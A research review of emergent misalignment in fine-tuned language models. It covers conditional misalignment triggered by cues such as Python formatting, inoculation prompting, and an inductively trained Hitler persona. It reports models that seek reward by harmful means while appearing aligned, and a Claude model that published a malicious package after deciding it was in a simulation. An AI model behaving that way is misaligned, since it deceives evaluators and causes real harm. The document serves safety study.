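A defence is of little use to customers if it prevents the model from learning their task. Adding harmless examples barely interfered with learning. Models still learned a version of arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, and learned to answer questions in Faroese. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions also reduced misalignment, but it completely prevented the model from learning the altered arithmetic. Adding an "evil" persona vector during training worked well in ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, however, a small Qwen model trained with the vector at high strength had 38% accuracy, compared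 with 66% before training and 91% after training without the vector.

The main drawback of adding randomly chosen examples was that answers became less coherent. The 7B model gave incoherent answers 30% of the time with 20% added, up from 18% with none.

### Why some examples should count for more

If fine-tuning selects among personas, an example should help only if the personas would respond to it differently. In the two-character calculation from earlier, a conversation changes the log odds of A by an amount proportional to r − w, where w is A's current weight and r is the probability, given the text, that A wrote it. Suppose A is a malicious Assistant with a weight of 50%, and the other character is an ordinary Assistant. If both are equally likely to answer a simple sum correctly, r stays at 50% and a correct answer has no effect. If the ordinary Assistant is ten times as likely to write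 a kind reply to a distressed user, that reply lowers r to 1/11, or about 9%, and the change is proportional to −0.41. With w at 50%, r − w can't go below −0.5, so even a much more revealing example would have little more effect.

Kaczér and colleagues looked for revealing examples by comparing how well two kinds of model predicted each candidate answer. They used several models that were already misaligned, none of which had trained on the dataset under test, and one aligned model. The score was

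s = (L₋ − L₊) / (L₊ + ε)

where L₋ is the average loss per token under the misaligned models, L₊ is the loss under the aligned model, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. The researchers call this selection by perplexity gap, since perplexity is another way to express average loss.

Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and adding them made the models less coherent on ordinary questions. The researchers therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning. With 5% added, the remaining high-scoring examples reduced misalignment in the 7B model to 1.0%, compared with 2.2% for random examples. Incoherence was 13% with the high-scoring examples and 18% with the random ones.

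Selected examples had a less consistent advantage in other settings. With 1% added, where each example should matter most, selected and random examples did about equally well (9.6% and 10.1% misalignment). In the 32B model with 5% added, selected examples did better on two datasets and worse on the other two. When the researchers left the refusals in, selected examples did worse than random ones on three of the four datasets, and misalignment averaged 11.3% compared with 5.2%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

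Refusals distinguish the two models well by this score, so their poor performance would be surprising if an example's value depended only on how revealing it is. They may have helped less because they mostly respond to harmful requests, while the test questions are harmless. If so, what an example teaches depends on how similar its prompt is to the test prompt, as it would in a context split.

Even if selected examples gave better results, that wouldn't be specific evidence for personas. Training on an answer that a misaligned model predicts badly produces a large correction to whatever made the model misaligned, whether or not that is a character. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues attribute the spread of misalignment to overlapping features. On that account, the useful examples would be those that weaken the harmful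 features.

### Villains in pretraining text

If fine-tuning selects a persona that the model learned from its pretraining text, training on that text again might also select it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers compared versions fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice from the same domain, then steered with the features that differed. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to make the Assistant evil. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% at most after harmful fine-tuning.

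The researchers then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top pages included fan-site descriptions of villains, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. The companies haven't published their pretraining data, so the pages came from an open collection that may only resemble it. The ranking also can't show that such pages taught the models these features.

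Vetter and colleagues turned the pages into training data in three ways:

- In the raw version, a user asked "Tell me about this" and the Assistant replied with the web page.
- In the reformatted version, one language model invented a suitable question, and another cleaned up the page while preserving its content and tone.
- In the synthetic version, a language model used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

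Training on 1,000 raw pages strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but the output often looked like web text instead of answers. Training on the reformatted pages produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model that reached this rate was incoherent 32% of the time. The synthetic pairs raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs inspired by pages for Gemma 3's feature also worked on Gemma 2, which gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time after training on them.

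Training on the raw pages strengthened a persona feature without making the model reliably misbehave, as did training GPT-4o on data that was 5% bad. Increases in activation of this size evidently aren't enough to cause reliable misbehavior.

The subject of the pages still mattered. Synthetic pairs inspired by random web pages led to 4.0% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for pairs inspired by the selected pages at the same learning rate. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content contributed more than the format and phrasing. That is true for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the pairs from random pages produced about 60% of the effect.

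### Format and authorship

The reformatted pages already had a question followed by a response, so that format alone isn't enough to change the persona. Unlike those pages, the synthetic answers responded directly to a user and were written by a language model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect an existing persona to the Assistant's role. If so, a villainous answer to a user would show the model that the Assistant is a villain, whereas a page about a villain would mostly show it that the Assistant can tell stories about villains.

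Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to maths problems. Neither the good nor the bad datasets activated the toxic persona feature much. GPT-4o sometimes gave misaligned answers, but mainly when it had also become incoherent. Models below the incoherence limit gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. When GPT-4o made small edits to the responses in four of these datasets, models trained on the edited versions were less incoherent and less misaligned, even though many of the edits were hard to notice.

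Kaczér and colleagues also found that the source of the answers affected coherence. In one variant of their defence, they kept the harmless prompts but replaced the dataset's answers with new ones from the original Qwen model. With 50% added, the 7B model was incoherent in 13% of its answers instead of 26%. Training on text that a model could have written itself seems to disrupt it less.

The proportions of a mix therefore don't fully describe a dataset. If people wrote half the examples in one character and a model wrote the other half in another, the two halves might not have equal influence. An experiment on mixing characters would need to use the same kind of author and the same format for both characters.

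### Realignment and the order of training

Examples can also have more effect if they come last. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then continued training it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. That is 140 examples, although the paper puts the number at 120, 200 and "a few hundred" in different places.

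Good examples did much less when they were mixed into the original data. A model trained on 75% insecure code still became mildly misaligned, even though the other 1,500 examples were secure. Bayesian updating ignores order, so it can't explain why 140 good examples at the end did more than 1,500 mixed in. However, comparing the number of examples exaggerates the contrast. The harmful training used batches of 64 by default, or about 94 steps, so realignment took more than a third as many steps.

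The good examples didn't fully undo the earlier training. The model realigned with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one realigned with secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained above the original level. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models can pass standard tests after such training but still misbehave when the prompt contains a coding cue.

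Answer length may make realignment look faster than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. The GPT-4o result should also be checked with answers of matched length.

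Two studies of other training stages also found that order matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added 500 million tokens of synthetic text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI in either the last 9% or the last 1% of base model training. These late additions changed the base models' behaviour more than spreading such text throughout training. *OrthAlign* (2025) trained a model for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders, using a method designed to stop the two from interfering. The model's win rate for helpfulness was 71% when helpfulness training came last and 62% when it came first. Harmlessness was 93% when harmlessness training came last and 88% when it came first. Helpfulness and harmlessness are goals rather than characters, but neither is harmful, so this experiment is closer to mixing two ordinary characters than the experiments on bad advice are.

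Early training can still have lasting effects. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which early exposure made models more resistant to later fine-tuning. The effects of early data may be harder to undo, even if late data change behaviour more at the time.

A later stage of training can change the balance between traits without introducing a new character. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) first made models misaligned, then trained them to be more consistent. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. These results fit the hypothesis that such training favours whichever answer is most common. In a majority vote over five answers, a trait that appears in 20% of answers would win only 6% of the time, while one that appears in 70% would win 84%.

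### Sudden changes during training

A model might adopt a persona abruptly during training, even if its data never change. Rao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the weights of a rank-1 LoRA adapter, where earlier work had reported a sharp transition. At each step, they drew one arrow from the adapter's current position to its position five steps earlier and another to its position five steps later. The cosine similarity between the arrows is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn, and +1 if it fully reverses direction. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives a cosine of 0.

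They found a sudden turn around step 200 of the first round of bad advice but not in the later rounds, and such signs didn't consistently match changes in the model's answers. The turn may only reflect the start of training, before a new adapter's direction has stabilized. It isn't good evidence that the model switched personas at that step.

### What the curves can distinguish

In the table below, the rates for the Qwen models are averages over the four harmful datasets. Each share is the proportion of all the training data made up of harmful examples.

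| Model | Data | Harmful share | Outcome | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct and incorrect health advice | 5% upwards | Misaligned answers appear at 25% | Delayed rise |
| GPT-4o | Secure and insecure code | 5% upwards | Misaligned answers appear at 75% | Later rise |
| GPT-4o | Either of these mixtures | 5% upwards | Toxic persona feature rises at 5% | Early, gradual rise |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful data, random additions | 100, 99, 95, 83, 67% | 18.8, 10.1, 2.2, 1.2, 0.4% misaligned | Steep fall, then nearly flat |
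| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful data, selected additions | Same | 18.8, 9.6, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2% misaligned | Steep fall, then nearly flat |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful data, random additions | Same | 30.3, 20.9, 5.2, 1.6, 1.0% misaligned | Steep fall, then nearly flat |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful data, selected additions | Same | 30.3, 21.8, 4.5, 0.8, 0.3% misaligned | Steep fall, then nearly flat |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions from the training domain | Harmful data, random additions | Same | 35.7, 35.6, 35.5, 35.6, 35.3% misaligned | Flat |

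If the model mixed personas in the same proportions as the data, the rate of misaligned answers would rise in a straight line with the share of harmful data. At 95% harmful data, the 7B model should then have given misaligned answers to about 17.9% of general questions, but it did so for only 2.2%. This rules out a proportional mixture that applies equally to every prompt. The code results for GPT-4o don't fit such a mixture well either, since some misaligned answers should have appeared well before the harmful share reached 75%.

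A delayed rise is compatible with a blended persona, because a character who is only somewhat malicious might not give answers bad enough for the grader to count until the share of bad data is large. The same curve could also come from a model that selects one of two characters and switches suddenly at some share of bad data. Telling a steep rise from a sudden jump would require testing many more shares between 25% and 75%, with several training runs at each.

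The Qwen results fit a context split best, because misalignment almost disappeared on general questions but stayed the same in the training domain. However, a single character who gives bad medical advice but is otherwise decent would produce the same averages. As in the earlier worked example, distinguishing the two would require several answers from each conversation, and none of these rates include that information.

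## When mixed data yields different personas in different contexts

A model that gives bad medical advice may have a single decent character with mistaken ideas about medicine, or it may switch to a malicious persona when prompts are medical. One way to look for the difference is to ask about another subject while including a reminder of the training data. If a question about a marriage mentions a hospital, the decent character should still give sensible advice, but the malicious persona might not.

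Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, applied this test to mixed training data. They call a model conditionally misaligned if it passes ordinary tests but gives harmful answers on many subjects when the prompt resembles the harmful part of its training data.

### A cue in the recipes

For one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were dangerous to eat. All the dangerous recipes were for fish or seafood and all the safe ones were for other dishes, so the dish was a perfect cue. They then asked eight open-ended questions, each in its ordinary form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. These are three of the results for GPT-4o after training on 20% dangerous recipes:

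| Question | Misaligned, ordinary version | Misaligned, version with fish or the sea |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored | 0% | 8.7% |

A model that had only learned to write dangerous fish recipes would not be expected to give harmful advice about earning money at sea. But the effect is small, and 1.4% is only one or two answers. The ordinary rates may also be above zero, since a model that gives misaligned answers 3% of the time would still give none in 100 answers about one time in 20.

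The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of dangerous recipes, but an appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several ordinary questions after training on a mix with only 10% dangerous recipes. As the share rose, misalignment became more common when the cue was present and also began to appear when it was absent. The models seem to have learned a general tendency toward misalignment as well as one that depends on the cue.

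### Insecure code among ordinary chats

The effect was much larger when the harmful and harmless data had nothing in common. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chats, then asked it the same eight questions with and without a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string. Before this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the prompt.

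| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers when the prompt contained the cue hardly depended on the share of insecure code in the training data. Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment on these prompts. This would be expected if the model treats coding prompts as a separate context, because all the coding answers in the data were insecure, however many chats were mixed in.

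The chats also explain why the rates on ordinary test questions stayed so low even at 90%. Unlike the secure code in Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the chats resembled those questions.

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern, including when bad security advice replaced the code. The cue in that case was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which a real user might easily make.

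The results for individual questions were less simple. When asked for its one wish, GPT-4o was most often misaligned when an intermediate share of its training data was insecure code, and less often when the share was higher. This held across six training runs at each of the main shares, so it probably isn't noise. A simple split doesn't predict it.

Training on the harmless data last removed far more of the conditional misalignment than mixing it in. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it, so a faint trace of the second persona remained. The original code dataset has 6,000 examples, so mixing it with the chats would have made about 38% of the data insecure code. If the trend in the table holds, the model would then have given misaligned answers 22% to 25% of the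 time with the Python prompt.

### A persona behind a formatting instruction

A model can learn a context-bound persona from harmless training examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format with start and end markers. Dubiński and colleagues tested the models again and reported that, when a question included the formatting instruction, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11% of open-ended questions. The researchers found nothing unusual when questions lacked the instruction.

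Fewer than 3% of the examples were therefore enough to create a persona with its own name and views, and to confine it to one format. Even with the cue, the persona appeared in only about a third of answers. Unless some of the trained models always answered the cue as Hitler and others never did, this is a persona mixture inside a context split, in which the cue makes the second persona possible but it appears at random.

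Adding a different instruction, "When roleplaying, be funny!", raised the rate to 69%, while "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered it to zero.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains bad examples. Inoculation prompting is an attempt to do this without changing the model's character. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out after training. The examples then show the Assistant following instructions, so they are weaker evidence that it is malicious.

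*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) includes a formula for how much of an answer such an instruction explains:

A = log₂ π(y | x, s) − log₂ π(y | x)

Here π is the probability that the untrained model gives answer y to question x, and s is the instruction. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Suppose every training answer to a question is the same bad answer. If the untrained model would give that answer 1% of the time without the instruction, its loss is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the instruction raises this to 50%, the loss is 1 bit. The instruction reduces the loss by 5.6 bits, so training only has to change the weights enough to remove the remaining bit.

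This fits earlier work, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which found that instructions work better the more strongly they elicit the bad behaviour. Several instructions tested in *Inoculation Adapters* often failed to elicit it, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. Telling the model to play a wicked adviser worked better.

However, the formula describes how much the model has to learn, not where it will apply what it learns. If every training prompt contains the same instruction, the data contain no examples of how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke (2026) that fixed training prompts can make wanted traits conditional as well as unwanted ones. Some of inoculation's apparent success could therefore come from models learning everything, good and bad, only for prompts that resemble the training prompts.

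Dubiński and colleagues found such conditional behaviour in models trained on several datasets, including one of insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Earlier work had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this dataset, a result the persona selection model explains well. But when the test question came with a similar remark about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

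After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that described it as a truth-seeking AI. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so.

The most extreme result came from the Hitler persona, when the researchers repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of answers, even with the old formatting cue. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some models also answered as Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt produced a trigger that only close paraphrases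 set off, so the breadth of the trigger is hard to predict.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such odd triggers. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, prompts elicited an inoculated behaviour more strongly when they produced activations more similar to those of the training context. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. Two instructions with opposite meanings could therefore have the same effect if the fine-tuned model represents them similarly. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.

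### Weakening the trigger

Training on bad examples may create a weaker trigger if the model could have written the examples itself. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. Some models trained on their own wrong answers and others on another model's. The rates below show how often the models gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions when the training instruction was present.

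| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The benefit varies widely between models, although GPT-4.1 was given a different instruction from the other two. A finer comparison gave more consistent results. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them by how unlikely the model to be trained was to produce them. With the instruction, misalignment rose from 0.2% for the most likely answers to 8.7% for the second least likely group in DeepSeek, and from 2.7% to 15.8% in Qwen. This fits the formula, because unlikely answers leave more for the weights to learn.

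Training on written reasoning along with the answers also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it, perhaps because the reasoning included a harmless explanation for each wrong answer.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that a short further round of training on fewer than 200 of the model's own answers removed most of the effect of the inoculation phrase and its paraphrases. Some hostile prompts still brought the behaviour back.

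### What keeps a behaviour in its context

In these experiments, fish, Python code or an unusual format indicated which persona had written the answer. Such a cue can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who found that models learn chance associations between the format of their training data and its content. The two teams in Warncke and colleagues' example could create such a cue without noticing if, for instance, one team wrote its prompts from a template.

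Some cues confine a behaviour better than others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, such as flattery and constantly mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured the narrowness of the behaviour:

Δ = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

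If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 30% under other prompts, Δ is 60 points. Before training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts spread less to other prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The paper's abstract states this relation backwards. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

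They explain this by proposing that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, and that training close to the default changes this shared part, while training far from it changes a part specific to certain prompts. To look for the two parts, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at certain tokens with those of the original model. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt's tokens, and broad ones more on the tokens that open the Assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation.

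An intervention gives some causal support. The researchers first trained the model to give its default responses under a playful prompt, then taught it a new behaviour under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions. But a control that left the distance almost unchanged also lowered the narrowness of sycophancy, to 16.9, so part of that drop came from the extra training.

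The model also needs enough examples of each persona to learn the condition. The 90 biographical answers were evidently enough, though training made seven passes over them. It's harder to say how many ordinary examples the model needs, because the original model already behaves ordinarily.

Capacity should matter as well. LoRA adapters had enough capacity to store a condition in DeepSeek-V3.1, but none of these experiments varied the adapter rank on mixed data. Which layers are trained may matter too. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) restricted fine-tuning to three neighbouring layers or blocks at a time. An unsafe persona spread to other domains more when early layers were trained, while sycophancy spread almost completely at any depth.

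### When a general change is cheaper

If the prompts contain no cue to which persona applies, training can only change the model's behaviour across all similar prompts. Even with such a cue, a general change may be a simpler way to fit the data.

Suppose a general shift towards malice lowers the loss by 1 bit on each harmful example and raises it by 0.5 bits on each harmless one. A conditional shift lowers the loss on harmful examples by the same amount and leaves it unchanged on harmless ones, but it is harder to learn, which we can count as a penalty of 0.1 bits per example.

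| Harmful share | Net gain from a general shift | Net gain from a conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20% | −0.2 | 0.1 |

When all the data are harmful, training favours the general shift because nothing in the data penalises it. Harmless examples do penalise it, so training then favours a shift that depends on the condition. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how adding harmless data could turn open misalignment into conditional misalignment without removing the malicious persona.

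There is some evidence that general solutions are easier to learn than narrow ones. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default, as Dubiński and colleagues summarise it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) to look for solutions that fit one narrow dataset equally well but left the model better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, but they may have missed some because they changed only the schedule.

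These findings can be reconciled with conditional misalignment because "narrow" has two meanings here. A model can be narrow in what it does wrong, for example if it writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, or in when it misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues' models were narrow only in the second sense, because they gave harmful answers on a wide range of subjects when the cue was present. Learning to adopt an existing malicious persona under a certain condition may still be easier than learning a single bad behavior.

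*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested. It notes that the competing explanations are hard to test against each other because they come from different models and training setups.

### Whether conduct and self-description agree

If a model has a single coherent persona, its description of itself should match its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in Qwen 2.5 32B after fine-tuning on six harmful datasets, in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They asked 350 sensitive questions ten times each and counted how many received at least one harmful answer. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled.

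| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent personas" and the other three "inverted personas". The results for Llama 3.1 70B split the same way, though less sharply. The inverted models rated themselves a little more misaligned than the original model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

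Another task showed each model two answers, one harmful and one harmless, and asked which it would be more likely to write. One of the two was the model's own. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. Because the two answers always differed in harmfulness, the results mainly show which kind of answer a model associates with itself, and are weak evidence of whether it can recognise its own writing.

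The inverted models could switch personas by context, with questions about the model itself bringing out the original Assistant and requests for advice bringing out another persona. They could also have a single persona that gives harmful advice and considers it good. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training strengthened traits that affect conduct without strengthening those that affect self-description. They found that the two kinds of trait had nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, much as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk-taking. But the directions were perpendicular in the coherent models as well, so this separation can't explain why only half of the models were inverted. Each model came from a single training run. Nobody yet knows what property of the data separates the inverted models from the coherent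 ones.

### Split personas in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might cause deployed models to show different personas in different contexts. *RL creates split personas*, a 2026 post, proposes that a model trained this way learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in a given context. The post presents no new experiments and describes the idea as far from proven.

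The proposed mechanism resembles the calculation above. If a coding task rewards cheating, training teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. Training on other tasks cancels the general lesson but only part of the conditional one. More alignment training in ordinary chats would then make the model behave well in chats without changing how it behaves in difficult coding tasks.

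The post applies this to an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet during a test. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. If training environments reward that conclusion and never punish it, a model could learn to reach it in difficult tasks while still answering correctly when someone asks directly whether an environment looks real. Its description of its own behaviour would then differ from what it does.

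A comment on *RL creates split personas* quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, about a model the company had trained on a broad range of ways to cheat for reward. According to the passage, the model sought reward even by harmful means, but it appeared aligned where nothing suggested grading, and it didn't seem to be aware of its tendency to cheat. This behavior fits a split between personas, but it would also fit a single character that tries to please whatever is grading it. The post leaves open which description is better.

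Another commenter claims that models that act misaligned generally predict they will act aligned, and proposes training models so that their predictions match their behavior. Weckauff and colleagues' coherent models are an exception, since they readily described themselves as misaligned.

### What a low average can hide

A low average rate of harmful answers could come from a blended, mildly bad persona that appears everywhere or from an intact second persona that the test rarely or never brings out. If a cue appears in one of every 1,000 prompts and leads to harmful answers 25% of the time, a test with 1,000 typical prompts has a 78% chance of finding no harmful answers. Testers who knew the cue would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one with 20 prompts that contained it. If the model had a blended persona with the same average rate, adding the cue would not change how often it gave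 harmful answers.

Testers usually don't know the cue, so even a broader set of tests may miss it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic in which safety training on chats removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Asking the model can't replace testing, because the inverted models would have passed.

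After its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company hasn't shown that split personas were the cause. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Such a test recreates a context that the company already knows to be dangerous, so it would still miss an unknown cue elsewhere in the training data.

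## Tests that would tell the accounts apart

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains one model on two harmless characters and then follows its answers and activations conversation by conversation. In February 2026, *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* still listed the effect of training on inconsistent personas as an open question.

The nearest precedent, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), uses functions instead of characters. Each fine-tuning run used two of five simple functions, such as 3x and x − 1. Every training document gave three input-output pairs from one of the two, without naming it, so if the first pair turned 10 into 30, the other pairs also followed 3x. The researchers trained 20 GPT-3.5 and 10 GPT-4 models and asked them to identify the pair of functions in a multiple-choice test. The models did poorly, but better than the baseline, so they had evidently learned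 something about both functions. But being able to identify both functions is different from keeping to one within a document, as a persona mixture has to do.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) trained much smaller transformers on an equal mix of two kinds of regression problem. Their predictions matched a Bayesian average of the two solutions, weighted by how probable each kind of problem was given the examples so far. When the examples give little evidence of which kind it is, this average lies between the two solutions, even though the model can solve both kinds.

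Data from existing persona experiments often can't show whether a model's identity and views change together, because researchers tend to ask each question in a new conversation. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports an experiment in which a model receives facts from a biography, then answers five questions about its identity and five about its views, each in a separate conversation and 20 times over. The results show how often the model adopts the identity and how often its views change, but not how often both happen in the same conversation.

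What follows is therefore a proposed design, not a study that anyone has carried out.

### Two characters with separable traits

Both characters should be harmless, so that neither safety training nor a grader's strict threshold for "misaligned" answers hides one of them. Call them A and B, as in the earlier example, and suppose they differ on six everyday preferences: planning trips or improvising, repairing old things or replacing them, working early or late, taking notes on paper or on a screen, living in a town or in the country, and giving presents or giving money. As before, on each preference A gives A's usual answer 90% of the time and B gives it 10%.

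The preferences have to be independent in the original model. If people who plan their trips also tend to work early, a model's answers on the two subjects will be correlated even when it has only one character. The preferences must also be compatible. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a failure in which a persona with conflicting views, such as support for military spending and social liberalism, collapses into a single consistent type. If a character halfway between A and B seemed contradictory, a model might fail to blend them for that reason alone.

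The fine-tuning chats would show only four of the six preferences and never name the speaker. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the effects of fine-tuning to spread to untrained traits, but that spread depends on correlations in the pretraining data, which independent preferences lack. The researchers could create these correlations by first training the model on third-person articles that describe both people and all six of their preferences. To avoid favouring a mixture from the start, the articles should also describe people with other combinations, including some in between.

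The descriptions should be long. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that when a model has only a few traits to go on, two independent runs will probably fill in the rest differently, which is not an error. With short descriptions, the withheld preferences could therefore vary between conversations even in a model with a single character.

Models trained only on A or only on B would show how far the withheld preferences spread at all. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* offers a way to describe this. It uses Φ⁻¹, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and fits a straight line:

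Φ⁻¹(rate outside the training domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside it)

The line fitted well for 14 pairs of subject areas across five models (R² of at least 0.9). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were good for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and weaker for unsafe advice (0.67). The paper follows one trait across subjects, so the researchers would have to check that the line also holds from one trait to another.

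Suppose it does, with α = 0 and β = 0.4. A rate of 90% on the trained preferences then corresponds to about 70% on the withheld ones, and 10% corresponds to about 30%. If A wrote 30% of the data, a persona mixture would average 42% on the withheld preferences and a blended persona 43%. These averages are too close to tell the accounts apart, so the test should check whether the model gives A's withheld answers in the same conversations in which it gives A's trained answers.

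### What to vary in training

A's share of the conversations would be 0, 10, 30, 45, 50, 55, 70, 90 or 100%, depending on the run. Each conversation would contain three answers, because training on conversations with only one answer would not push a model to keep the characters apart. A smaller set of runs with one answer per conversation could test that prediction.

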